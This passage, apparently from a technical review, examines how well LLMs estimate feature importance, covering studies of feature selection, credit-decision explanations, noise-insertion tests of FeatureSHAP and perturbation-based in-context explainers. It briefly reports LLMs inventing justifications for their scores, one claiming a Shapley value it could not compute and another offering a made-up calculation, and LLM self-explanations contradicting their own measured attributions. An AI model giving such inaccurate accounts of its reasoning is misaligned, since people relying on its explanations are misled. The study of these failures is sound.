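Earlier work had asked LLMs for importance scores without showing them any input or output. *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) used LLMs for feature selection, which means choosing which columns of a table to use to predict an outcome. The LLMs received the outcome and the column names, such as "heart failure" and "blood pressure", but no rows of data. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

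Jeong and colleagues tried three ways of asking:

- LLM-Score asks about one feature at a time and requests a score between 0 and 1. There is no fixed total, so every feature can score high or low.
- LLM-Rank presents the full list and asks for it in order of importance.
- LLM-Seq builds up a selection in a dialogue. The LLM adds one feature at a time and learns after each choice how well a model trained on the selection so far performs.

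With GPT-4, the three methods gave similar results on most datasets. Worked examples, background on the dataset and step-by-step reasoning did not consistently improve results across the LLMs.

They tested the choices on 14 small datasets. For each one, they trained a simple regression model on the top 10% of features, then on the top 20%, and so on up to all of them, and summarised performance over the whole range. One of the comparison methods was LASSO, a form of regression that discards less useful features by shrinking their coefficients to zero. LASSO learns from the data, which the LLM never sees. Some of the results for LLM-Score with GPT-4 were:

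| Prediction task | Measure | Random choice | GPT-4 | LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a bank client opens a deposit | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.741 | 0.869 | 0.882 |
| Whether a YouTube channel has over 20 million subscribers | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.695 | 0.847 | 0.826 |
| House prices in Miami | Error (lower is better) | 0.278 | 0.235 | 0.231 |
| Used car prices | Error (lower is better) | 2.40 | 1.44 | 0.85 |

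GPT-4 beat random choice on all 14 datasets. LASSO did better than GPT-4 on 11 of them, and the gap was large on the used-car dataset. Jeong and colleagues call GPT-4's performance competitive with LASSO, which is fair for many of the datasets.

Memorised data cannot explain all of GPT-4's success. Four of the datasets, including the YouTube one, appeared after its training data ended. GPT-4 also did well on three tables of about 3,000 features that Jeong and colleagues extracted from restricted-access hospital records. But its choices depended on the column names. When Jeong and colleagues replaced these with labels such as "feature_1", GPT-4 did worse than random choice on 11 of the 14 datasets.

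These results concern which features predict the outcome in the data. LLM-Score can run before anyone has trained a model, and it gives a feature the same score for every row of the table and every model later trained on it. A high score means that the feature tends to carry information about the outcome, but not that a particular model used it or that it changed a particular output. In the health survey example, an LLM would have good reason to rate body mass index highly as a predictor of death, but the linear model in that study did not use it at all.

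The scores did not correspond to any standard measure of importance either. Jeong and colleagues compared them with six measures, including correlation with the outcome and the average size of each feature's SHAP values in a trained model. Larger LLMs generally agreed better with the measures, but no LLM consistently matched one measure more closely than the others. Changing the scale to 0 to 10, or to 8 to 24, also changed the order of the features, though less so for larger models.

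Asking the LLMs to explain their scores did not clarify what the numbers meant. The largest Llama 2 model described its 0.7 for "number of times pregnant" as a Shapley value but, when challenged, answered that it could not compute one without data. GPT-3.5's explanation for a score of 0.6 was an invented calculation that contained an arithmetic error.

### Later tests of selection by name

Later work mostly supports using column names to supplement data. In *LLM4FS*, Li and Xiu (2025) tested newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5, and got the best results from a hybrid in which the LLM receives samples of the data and uses conventional selection methods. According to *LLM-FS-Agent* (2025), when data are scarce, an LLM that analyses them unaided often performs worse than one that relies on names and descriptions.

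Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) report less favourable results for LLMs in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*. They gave two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, the column names and summary statistics such as each column's average and range. On six datasets set aside for evaluation, conventional methods generally led to better predictions. Qwen kept only about 30% of the features, which could explain part of the gap, so they limited the conventional methods to about a third of the features and compared them with a version of Qwen they had trained for the task. The best conventional method for classification reached an average AUROC of 0.890, against 0.799 for the trained Qwen.

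To separate the effect of the names from that of the statistics, they also ran a condition in which they gave every column another column's name and left the statistics in place. On a dataset of house prices, the features that Qwen chose under the real names explained 89% of the variation in price (an $R^2$ of 0.886). Under the shuffled names, the figure fell to 54%. Qwen followed the names even when the statistics beside them belonged to other columns. Its selections in the two conditions shared many names but no actual columns.

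The effect was smaller on the classification datasets. Memar and colleagues ran the name experiment only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and a current LLM might well detect the mismatch when a column called "year built" has an average of 2. The experiment still shows that an LLM can depend on informative names to select features well, and so select badly when the names mislead. An LLM attributor for tabular data could make the same kind of error whenever the explained model uses a column in an unexpected way.

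### Explaining individual loan predictions

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked LLMs about single outputs of particular models, which are what an attribution method has to explain. US lenders, for example, must give reasons for certain credit decisions, and they usually name a few main factors. A plausible reason that had no effect on the decision would mislead the applicant.

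The researchers used 39,239 loans made between 2007 and 2011 by LendingClub, an online lender. Each loan had 24 features, such as income, loan amount and interest rate. They trained two models, logistic regression and XGBoost, to predict the probability of default. Logistic regression adds up the effects of the features. XGBoost combines many decision trees, so the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others. XGBoost predicted default better, though neither model was very strong.

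Geng and colleagues made a separate reference ranking for each model. For XGBoost, they ranked the features by their SHAP values for each loan. For logistic regression, they ranked them by the feature's coefficient multiplied by its value for that borrower. They then tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 loans, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of default and of repayment.

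In one task, the LLMs received the reference ranking and had to return it unchanged, with instructions not to reorder features based on what they knew about credit. The 3,000 outputs contained one error, in which Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". Every other output listed all the features in the right order. This is reassuring for a lender that wants an LLM to turn computed attributions into readable text, but the task only tested copying.

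In the other task, the LLMs had to work out the ranking themselves. The zero-shot prompt named the type of model and gave the predicted probability of default and the borrower's 24 values. It asked for the four features that most likely contributed to the prediction. Geng and colleagues scored each answer by top-K overlap, the share of the reference's top $K$ features that also appear in the LLM's top $K$:

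$$\text{Overlap@}K = \frac{|\hat{T}^{(K)} \cap T^{(K)}|}{K}$$

where $T^{(K)}$ is the reference set and $\hat{T}^{(K)}$ is the LLM's. Order within the top $K$ does not count. Someone who picked four of the 24 features at random would have a 4 in 24 chance of a match with each pick, so the expected overlap is 4/24, or 0.167. In general, the chance level is $K$ divided by the number of features.

| | Logistic regression, zero-shot | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, zero-shot | XGBoost, two examples |
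|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |
| Random choice | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Without examples, the best result was 0.233, or less than one correct feature out of four. With two worked examples, GPT-4-turbo averaged about two out of four for logistic regression. Only 21 of the 3,000 answers given after examples named all four reference features.

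### Why some answers were worse than random

Three of the six zero-shot results are clearly below 0.167, roughly what an LLM would score by guessing, so ignorance alone would not explain them. Random picks would miss all four reference features for about 46% of borrowers, but Claude missed all four for 76% when explaining logistic regression, which means its choices must have differed systematically from the reference.

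The reference for logistic regression is a likely cause. It multiplies each feature's coefficient by its raw value, without subtracting the average for all borrowers. Suppose the coefficient is −0.005 for each point of FICO score (a common US credit score) and 0.15 for each recent credit inquiry. One borrower has a score of 710 and no inquiries, and another has a score of 750 and eight inquiries.

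| | FICO contribution | Inquiries contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower with 710 and no inquiries | −3.55 | 0 |
| Borrower with 750 and eight inquiries | −3.75 | 1.20 |
| Difference between the two | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The FICO score ranks first for both borrowers because everyone's score is a large number. But the inquiries account for much more of the difference between the two borrowers, and a credit analyst would probably mention the inquiries when explaining why the second is riskier.

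The worked examples that Geng and colleagues gave the LLMs fit this explanation. One borrower had unremarkable FICO scores of 710 and 714 and an annual income of $6 million. The reference ranking put income first, followed by the highest and lowest FICO scores and then the loan's sub-grade (the lender's own risk rating). The same four features lead another ranking in the paper, apparently also from the logistic regression, which places debt-to-income ratio 11th, loan grade 12th, use of available credit 16th and interest rate 17th. An LLM that named these four lower-ranked features would have scored zero, even though they are sensible reasons for a credit decision.

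Near-duplicate features make this problem worse. The highest and lowest FICO scores differ by four points for every borrower shown in the paper, and both can be among the four features in the reference. An LLM that tries to list four distinct reasons would name at most one of them.

Claude's large shortfall on logistic regression disappeared when Geng and colleagues asked for a ranking of all 24 features. Gemini never returned a complete list, but the other two LLMs did. Their zero-shot overlaps for logistic regression were:

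| Features compared | Random choice | GPT-4-turbo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.208 | 0.392 | 0.210 |
| Top 10 | 0.417 | 0.475 | 0.537 |
| Top 15 | 0.625 | 0.647 | 0.773 |
| Top 20 | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.892 |

Claude's overlap with the reference was at chance for the top 5 features but well above chance for the top 10 and top 15. Claude seems to have recognised many of the features that the reference ranks highly, but placed them lower. Kendall's tau for the features that appeared in both top-10 lists was −0.24, which is consistent with this. Tau is 1 when two lists agree on the order of every pair of features and −1 when they disagree on every pair.

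GPT-4-turbo's overlap nearly doubled, from 0.199 when it listed four features to 0.392 for the top five in a full ranking. The borrowers and the explained model were the same, and the overlap expected by chance rises only from 0.167 to 0.208, so most of the improvement must come from the changed request. A lender could therefore get different reasons for the same decision depending on how many it asked for.

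### Do the LLMs draw on general knowledge of credit?

Geng and colleagues think that the zero-shot answers reflect what the LLMs have learned about credit risk in general, not the specific model being explained. This is consistent with Memar and colleagues' experiments, in which Qwen followed column names. It also follows from what the prompt contains, because two logistic regressions with different coefficients could give a borrower the same probability of default, and the LLM could not tell them apart.

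General knowledge of credit has some use in prediction. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), LLMs classified loans without any training examples. The features with the largest SHAP values were much the same for the LLMs as for LightGBM, a model similar to XGBoost that was trained on loan data. Sub-grade, grade, annual income and interest rate were among the most important for both. But knowing which features matter across thousands of loans is different from knowing which four mattered most for one borrower. If the LLMs in the study by Geng and colleagues had the same kind of knowledge, it raised their overlap with XGBoost's attributions only slightly above chance at best.

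Zero-shot overlap was higher for XGBoost than for logistic regression, but Geng and colleagues changed the attribution method along with the model. This makes their more specific suggestion, that a more accurate model may agree better with common sense about credit, less convincing. SHAP measures a feature's contribution relative to an average prediction, so an ordinary FICO score gets a small attribution. The logistic regression ranking has no such baseline. The increase in Claude's overlap from 0.064 to 0.233 could therefore come entirely from the better reference ranking rather than the better model. Subtracting each feature's average before multiplying by its coefficient would bring the logistic regression ranking much closer to SHAP, and comparing the LLMs' existing answers with it would show which explanation is right.

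The gain from worked examples also has more than one possible explanation. Each prompt with examples showed the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk and the correct top four features for each. Geng and colleagues suggest that the examples helped more with logistic regression because its attributions follow a more uniform pattern, while XGBoost's vary from borrower to borrower. If so, an LLM could improve by repeating names from the examples. Copying the low-risk borrower's four features would have given a perfect score on the other ranking printed in the paper. The study has no baseline that returns the same four features for everyone, so 0.515 may reflect little understanding of the individual loan.

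*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) found that LLMs' explanations often disagreed with SHAP values even when the LLMs were explaining their own classifications. The LLMs classified financial data and then explained how each feature had affected the result. In some cases, an LLM said a feature had a positive effect when the SHAP values computed from its classifications showed a strongly negative one.

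The three LLMs in the credit study are no longer the strongest available. Newer ones may contain more information about lending, which could improve their predictions of what a typical credit model does. They still would not have the coefficients of a particular lender's model, and for a logistic regression the lender can compute exact contributions from those coefficients with very little computation.

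## Tests with features that are known not to matter

Real prompts have no list of correct attribution scores, but a researcher can add a feature whose correct score seems obvious. The researcher inserts a passage unrelated to the task, confirms that the explained model's output stays the same, and checks how much importance an attribution method assigns to the passage. Vitale and colleagues used this test to compare FeatureSHAP with GPT-5-mini as an LLM attributor. Both assigned very little importance to the irrelevant passages, but FeatureSHAP's low scores result largely from how the test selects its cases.

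### How FeatureSHAP scores an input

FeatureSHAP works in four steps:

1. A splitter (GPT-4.1-mini or a parser) divides the input into features.
2. A modifier deletes one or more features and leaves the others unchanged.
3. The explained model runs on each shortened input, and a comparator measures how similar the new output is to the original, from 0 to 1.
4. A Shapley calculation turns these similarities into one score per feature. The scores sum to 1.

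Vitale and colleagues compare code using CodeBLEU, which combines overlap in wording, overlap in syntax and similarity in data flow. They compare summaries using BERTScore. They decided against only checking whether the code works, because the original program and the new one might both fail, and that check would then miss any difference between them.

The scores depend on where the splitter, GPT-4.1-mini, puts the boundaries, so the researchers tested it separately. They ran it ten times on each coding prompt. On average, 86% of the runs produced the most common split, and at least half of the prompts were split the same way all ten times. For the least stable prompts, the most common split appeared in only two runs. One of the researchers also split 400 prompts by hand. For pairs of positions a fixed distance apart, GPT-4.1-mini and the researcher disagreed 12% of the time about whether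 both positions belonged to the same feature. When the prompts were instead cut at the end of each sentence, the disagreement with the researcher was 26%.

Running the explained model on every subset of the features takes a lot of compute, so FeatureSHAP can use a sample of the subsets instead. The sampling ratio controls what share of them it tries.

### Inserting irrelevant passages

Vitale and colleagues explained the outputs of GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters). The models wrote code for prompts from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and summarised 846 Python functions from CodeSearchNet.

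The researchers added one noise feature at a random position in each input and kept it about as long as the other features. They used two types of noise:

- Nonsensical noise came from a pool of 20 sentences written by a GPT model, such as "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive". The researchers checked the pool by hand to make sure that no sentence could pass for an instruction.
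- Realistic noise was a feature taken at random from another input in the same benchmark. A prompt about handling strings might receive an instruction to implement binary search.

They then ran the explained model with and without the noise and kept the case only if the two outputs matched exactly. To reduce random variation, they set the models to always choose the most likely next token. They also left out inputs with more than 12 features, which removed about 13% of BigCodeBench and 6% of CodeSearchNet.

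Suppose a prompt has eight real features and one noise feature. A method that could not tell them apart would give each feature an equal share, 1/9 or about 0.111. A share of 0.02 for the noise feature is less than a fifth of that.

Most of the benchmark inputs had fewer features than this. The researchers also tried random scores, scaled to sum to 1, which give each feature an equal share on average. The noise received an average of 0.146 to 0.194, which corresponds to inputs of about five to seven features, including the noise. These averages are the right baseline for the other methods.

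### The noise scores

The first table gives average scores for the nonsensical sentences. Vitale and colleagues built FeatureSHAP on TokenSHAP, which scores single tokens (words or fragments of words), so the researchers added up the scores of the tokens in each nonsensical sentence.

| Task | Explained model | Cases left | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Qwen 3B | 245 | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
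| Writing code | Qwen 7B | 395 | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.161 |
| Writing code | Qwen 32B | 341 | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.167 |
| Writing code | GPT-4.1-nano | 127 | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.180 |
| Summarising code | Qwen 3B | 159 | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.173 |
| Summarising code | Qwen 7B | 284 | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.194 |
| Summarising code | Qwen 32B | 203 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
| Summarising code | GPT-4.1-nano | 217 | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.181 |

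FeatureSHAP gave the noise the lowest average score in every row, and its median was always 0. The filter may partly explain its lead over TokenSHAP. The filter confirms that deleting the whole sentence doesn't change the output, and FeatureSHAP deletes whole sentences. TokenSHAP deletes smaller pieces, which can leave a garbled sentence that changes the output.

Vitale and colleagues tried the LLM attributor only on the realistic noise. FeatureSHAP's median was again 0 in every row.

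| Task | Explained model | Cases left | FeatureSHAP, mean | Attributor, mean | Attributor, median | Random scores, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Qwen 3B | 114 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.157 |
| Writing code | Qwen 7B | 210 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.170 |
| Writing code | Qwen 32B | 145 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.146 |
| Writing code | GPT-4.1-nano | 54 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.163 |
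| Summarising code | Qwen 3B | 119 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.163 |
| Summarising code | Qwen 7B | 186 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.180 |
| Summarising code | Qwen 32B | 143 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.166 |
| Summarising code | GPT-4.1-nano | 148 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.190 |

Across all 1,119 cases, the noise received an average of 0.021 from FeatureSHAP and 0.025 from the attributor. Both averages are far below those from random scoring and the 0.111 of the nine-feature example. FeatureSHAP had the lower average in five rows and the attributor in three.

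A paired statistical test favoured FeatureSHAP in six rows, including the last, where its average is higher. This can happen because the test depends on how often one method scores lower than the other and gives less weight to a few extreme values. Suppose FeatureSHAP gives the noise 0 in nine cases and 0.35 in the tenth, while the attributor gives it 0.02 in nine cases and 0.13 in the tenth. FeatureSHAP scores lower in nine of the ten cases, but its average is higher, at 0.035 against 0.031.

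The difference between 0 and 0.02 matters little in practice. Every median for the attributor is 0, 0.01 or 0.02, and an LLM that has to divide a total of 1 among features may write 0.01 or 0.02 for one it judges useless. A programmer who wanted to shorten a prompt would delete a passage with a score of 0.02 as readily as one with a score of 0. An occasional score of 0.35 for an irrelevant passage would do more harm.

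### Why FeatureSHAP's low scores are largely built in

Vitale and colleagues describe their sampling in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They say they set a limit of 12 features because exact Shapley values require computation over every subset. But they also report a sampling ratio of 0, "considering only the essential feature combinations". If those combinations are the ones with a single feature missing, FeatureSHAP measures the effect of deleting each feature from the full input and never tries the smaller subsets.

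Related work supports this reading. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, applies the same approach to the tools that an LLM agent can use, such as a calculator or a stock price service. With $n$ tools and a sampling ratio of $\rho$, the number of combinations is about

$$n + \rho\,(2^n - n - 1)$$

The first $n$ combinations each leave out one tool, and the rest are random. With eight tools, a ratio of 0.5 gives about 130 combinations, and a ratio of 0 gives only the eight that leave out a single tool. A public adaptation of the TokenSHAP code, written for financial news, also returns only the combinations that leave out exactly one feature when the ratio is 0.

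FeatureSHAP's running costs support the same conclusion. On samples of 400 inputs from each benchmark, it tried an average of about seven combinations per coding prompt and five per function to summarise, or roughly one for each feature. Trying every subset of only six features would take more than 60. This also weakens the case for using an LLM attributor to save money, since its single request replaces about seven runs of a cheap model. With GPT-4.1-nano, FeatureSHAP cost about $0.002 per coding prompt, including the splitter.

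The filter compares the model's output for the noisy prompt with its output for the original prompt and discards every case in which they differ. When FeatureSHAP removes only the noise from the noisy prompt, it restores the original prompt and makes the same comparison. The output does not change in any of the remaining cases, so this comparison provides no basis for crediting the noise.

In the nine-feature example, suppose that deleting the real features one at a time lowers the similarity by 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and that deleting the noise doesn't change it. The reductions happen to sum to 1, so they can be used directly as scores, and the noise gets 0 instead of 0.111.

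The adapted TokenSHAP code reaches the same result by a slightly longer route. It takes the average similarity over the runs that include a feature and subtracts the average over the runs that lack it. If $s_i$ is the similarity after deleting only feature $i$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average of all $n$ such similarities, single removals give

$$\hat{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j - s_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(\bar{s} - s_i)$$

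The noise has a similarity of 1, the highest possible, so no feature can have a lower estimate than the noise. In the example, the noise gets −0.125 and the most important feature gets 0.325. This adapted version of TokenSHAP then rescales the estimates so that the lowest becomes 0.

FeatureSHAP's average noise scores are not exactly 0, possibly because some cases end in ties. If the model writes the same code whichever single feature is removed, the adapted code gives every feature the same score, which becomes an equal share once the scores sum to 1. If one case in ten ended in a tie among six features, the average noise score would be 0.017, close to the reported figures. Another possible cause is that the explained model sometimes gave different answers to the same input, which Vitale and colleagues acknowledge they only partly prevented.

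### When the exact Shapley value is not zero

A passage can pass the filter and still have a Shapley value above 0. Naudot and colleagues state that a feature is certain to get 0 only if it adds nothing to any group of other features. With eight real features, there are 256 such groups, and the filter checks only the one that contains all eight.

We can keep the sorting prompt's task and its constraint about capital letters but replace the museum sentence with "Use binary search to find a name." Suppose the coding model ignores the new sentence whenever the task is present. Without the task, it writes a search function, which partly resembles the sorting function. The similarity is 0.3 for the search sentence alone and 0.5 for the search sentence with the constraint. The other values are still 0.6 for the task alone, 0.2 for the constraint alone and 1.0 for both.

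A different problem arises when a prompt states the same constraint twice. Suppose two sentences each tell the model to ignore case, and either is enough. Deleting one changes nothing because the other remains.

| Prompt | Feature | Exact Shapley value | Score from single removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the search sentence | Task | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| | Constraint | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| | Search sentence | 0.15 | 0 |
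| With the constraint twice | Task | 0.73 | 1 |
| | First constraint | 0.13 | 0 |
| | Second constraint | 0.13 | 0 |

In the noise test, the search sentence's exact Shapley value of 0.15 would count as an error, while the 0 from single removals would count as correct. A programmer who only cares about the full prompt might prefer the 0, since deleting the sentence leaves the code unchanged. But single removals also give 0 to both copies of the constraint, even though deleting both would change the code. The noise test cannot detect this weakness because it only records the score of the inserted passage.

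*AgentSHAP* includes a similar test with a higher sampling ratio. Horovicz added four unrelated tools, such as a music player and a hotel booking service, to three useful ones and set the ratio to 0.5. The tool needed for each question received an average score of 0.53, while the unrelated tools averaged 0.07, about half of what each tool would get if the seven shared credit equally. The expected tool ranked first for six of the seven questions. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the FeatureSHAP study, which used a different explained model and similarity measure. Still, the result is consistent with irrelevant features receiving some credit once a method samples smaller subsets.

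### What the attributor's low scores show

The LLM attributor deletes nothing, so the overlap with the filter does not help it in the same way. Using the text alone, GPT-5-mini successfully recognised passages that do not belong, giving the realistic noise between 9% and 18% of the attribution it received under random scoring.

The test is weaker evidence that the attributor can tell what the explained model relied on. Vitale and colleagues point out that an LLM can detect the noise from its "semantic incongruity" with the rest of the prompt. An instruction about binary search looks out of place to any model in a prompt about strings. The filter discards every prompt whose output changed, so the test keeps only cases in which the text that looks out of place did not affect the output.

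Requiring identical output excludes most prompts. About 990 BigCodeBench prompts had few enough features for the test. After the researchers added realistic noise in the form of an irrelevant requirement, between 54 of these prompts (about 5%, for GPT-4.1-nano) and 210 (about 21%, for the 7B Qwen model) produced exactly the same code as before. For the rest, at least one character changed. Many of these changes may have been trivial, such as a different variable name, and some of GPT-4.1-nano's may have been random variation. But where the noise substantially affected the model's output, a faithful attribution would give it a substantial score, while an attributor that relies on incongruity would still give it almost none.

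These discarded cases would make a better test of the attributor than the ones the researchers kept. The filter has already produced both outputs for each case, so a researcher could measure how much the noise changed the code and check whether the attributor's score rises with the size of the change. If the score stayed near 0 throughout, the attributor would be judging relevance to the task rather than influence on the model.

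The test also doesn't check the scores given to the real features. In the nine-feature example, an attributor could give 0.05 to the most important feature and 0.40 to one of the least important, and still get a perfect noise score of 0. Vitale and colleagues restricted the test to the noise because it was the only feature whose lack of effect they could establish. They describe a low noise score as necessary but not sufficient for a correct attribution. They also had FeatureSHAP's and GPT-5-mini's scores for the real features, but they do not report a rank correlation between them, which would have shown whether the two methods agree on which features matter.

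### What a person would have scored

No person scored the features in the noise test, so how people would score them is a guess. They would probably give the sentence about zebras a 0. Their scores for realistic noise are harder to predict, because the researchers chose it at random and checked only whether it changed the output.

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the five most common words in a text, and the sentence "If the input is empty, return an empty list" is randomly chosen from another prompt and added to it. The explained model's code already handled empty input, so its output stays the same and the case passes the filter. A programmer who reads the prompt beside the code sees a sensible requirement that the code meets, and might reasonably give the sentence 0.10.

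The noise test would count that 0.10 as an error. The value is wrong about the explained model, but it could exactly match what programmers would mark. A high noise score can therefore mean either that an LLM misunderstood the prompt or that it read the prompt as a person would.

The published averages are not enough to determine how often this happened. If an attributor gave such sentences 0.10 in one case out of ten and gave the noise 0.017 in the rest, its average would be 0.025, the same as GPT-5-mini's. A researcher could find out by asking several programmers to score the retained inputs without telling them which feature was the noise.

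People could also make the opposite mistake. A programmer would probably dismiss the sentence about zebras even if it changed the code, because they could not see its effect from one prompt and one output. An LLM attributor would probably do the same.

### The survey of 37 participants

Vitale and colleagues collected human judgements of FeatureSHAP's explanations, but not of the attributor's. They recruited 37 people through their academic network, including 18 doctoral students, 8 master's students and 7 people working in industry. Each reviewed six explanations of outputs from GPT-4.1-nano, three for writing code and three for summarising it. The researchers picked short, medium and long inputs for each task.

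Participants saw the input, the output and FeatureSHAP's score for each feature as a percentage, with darker highlighting for higher scores. One example was a function that creates a computing instance on a cloud service and waits for the operation to finish. FeatureSHAP gave 45.5% to the line that names the function and 0% to a line that stores the operation's name.

Participants first rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the ones that mattered most to the output. They also rated whether the highlighting helped them understand the output, check it against the input, and decide whether to accept, change or reject it. For both tasks, the median rating was 4 on the first question and on the questions about usefulness. The lowest median on the first question was 3, for the medium-length coding prompt.

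Some participants described practical uses in their comments. One planned to reword a prompt after seeing that the model had put little weight on the part about regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Others had reservations. One wrote that the highlighting "sometimes misses key requirements", and another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but neglected the rest.

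The participants saw only one input and one output for each example, so they could not know which features the model had relied on. Their ratings on the first question therefore measure plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg's objection implies, although Vitale and colleagues treat them as a measure of faithfulness.

Even as a measure of plausibility, the ratings are hard to interpret. Participants saw FeatureSHAP's answer before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to approve it. They did not rate random scores or scores from GPT-5-mini, so a median of 4 does not show that FeatureSHAP's explanations are more convincing than the alternatives. The survey asked participants who gave a rating below 4 on the first question to suggest a better order for the features. Those rankings are the closest the survey came to independent human attributions, but the published results do not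 include them.

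## Letting the language model probe the model it explains

An LLM attributor that reads only one prompt and one output has to guess how the explained model would react to other inputs. Researchers have tried to replace this guess with evidence, either by putting the results of perturbations into the LLM's prompt or by letting the LLM choose the perturbations. LLMs have made reasonable use of about a dozen results, but GPT-4o did very badly when it had to turn several hundred into scores.

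### Perturbation results in the prompt

Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) made one of the first attempts in *In-Context Explainers*. They had GPT-4 explain classifiers of tabular data, such as one that predicts whether a blood donor will return, in roughly the way LIME does. For each input, they made 10,000 copies with a little random noise added to the features, and picked 16 on which the classifier was most confident. They gave GPT-4 the changes in the feature values and the resulting change in the predicted class, and asked it to rank the features, labelled A, B, C and so on, by importance.

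They compared three kinds of prompt (ICL stands for in-context learning, which means learning from examples in a prompt):

- Perturb ICL gives the 16 results and tells the LLM to think about the question before it answers.
- Perturb+Guide ICL gives the same results with a procedure. The LLM rates each feature from 0 to 100 and inserts it into a running ranking.
- Explain ICL gives no perturbations. It shows a few other inputs with the classifier's outputs and the rankings that an existing method such as LIME produced for them, and the LLM continues the pattern.

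With the first two prompts, GPT-4 was about as faithful as LIME when LIME also had only 16 altered copies. The guided version agreed better with a logistic regression's coefficients, by 7% for the choice of top features and 16% for their exact positions. With its usual 1,000 copies, LIME recovered the logistic regression's ranking almost perfectly.

When Jeong and colleagues hid the column names in their feature selection tests, GPT-4 usually did worse than random choice. Here it had no names either, only letters, so whatever it got right must have come from the 16 results.

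Kroeger and colleagues also report that GPT-4 beat SHAP, but at least part of that result comes from how they scored the explanations. For logistic regression, they based the correct ranking of features on the coefficients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. SHAP measures how much each feature's actual value contributed to the output. Suppose a model computes $2a + b$, with a baseline of zero and an input where $a = 0.1$ and $b = 3$. The coefficients rank $a$ first. The contributions are 0.2 and 3, so SHAP ranks $b$ first and is scored as wrong, even though it ranked the contributions correctly. For neural networks, the researchers perturbed the top-ranked features with noise of the same size as in GPT-4's examples and measured the change in the prediction. This also favours methods that measure sensitivity to small changes.

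Explain ICL has a similar problem. After seeing four examples of an existing method's explanations, GPT-4 produced explanations about as faithful as the method's own. But in a logistic regression, the ranking of features by sensitivity is the same for every input, so an LLM could score perfectly by copying the ranking from any example. The credit-risk study also gave LLMs worked examples, so its results may reflect copying too.

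For reviews, the researchers showed GPT-4 the words and the results of deleting some of them. On one of the three review datasets, masking the three words GPT-4 ranked highest changed a sentiment classifier's prediction 35% more than masking random words did. For LIME, the figure was 30% with 16 examples and about 41% with its full sample. Some of GPT-4's result may come from knowing which words express approval, but the researchers did not check this by running a version without the deletion results.

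### When more evidence stops helping

If an LLM combined perturbation results as a regression does, its explanations should improve as it receives more of them. Menevse, Raza and colleagues (2027) tested this in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Local Explanations for Linear Additive Models*, presented in July 2026. They used linear additive models because each feature's true contribution can be read directly from the model, without a second attribution method as the reference. The LLM explanations did not consistently recover the true contributions. They were comparable to LIME when the prompt contained few examples, but their quality levelled off or fell as the researchers added more.

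That fits a result from the earlier experiments by Kroeger and colleagues. GPT-4 did significantly better when the prompt listed the changes in the features than when it listed the altered values, which GPT-4 would have had to subtract from the originals. The two formats contain nearly the same information, but the altered values require the LLM to do more arithmetic itself, and the amount grows with every added row.

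A good control gives the same evidence to a simple algorithm. In the benchmark *Pando* (2026), GPT-5.1 infers a model's decision rule from 10 labelled inputs, and the control is a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the same 10 labels. *Pando* also compares the fields GPT-5.1 mentions in its rule with the fields that determine the decision.

A single well-chosen perturbation might be easier to use than a long list. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o classify reviews as positive or negative and name the words that mattered most. In one condition, the LLM first rewrote the review with as few edits as possible to flip its own classification, then chose the words after seeing both versions. They scored the choice by masking the chosen words, having the LLM fill the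 gaps to reverse the sentiment, and checking whether its classification flipped.

On sentences from film reviews, the word GPT-4o ranked most important passed this test 69% of the time with the rewritten version and 62% without it. On long reviews, its top three words passed 46% of the time with it and 44% without. Each dataset had 100 reviews, so the gains were only seven reviews and two reviews. The test is also rather generous, because it measures whether new words in those positions could reverse the sentiment, even if the original words didn't drive the classification.

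### GPT-4o and the medical classifier

*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026), from McMaster University in Canada, is the most thorough test of an LLM that runs its own perturbations. The researchers trained BioLinkBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict whether a clinical study was methodologically rigorous, then explained its predictions. They chose 200 studies with predicted probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, so uncertain cases were more common than usual. The texts contained 80,901 tokens, about 400 each.

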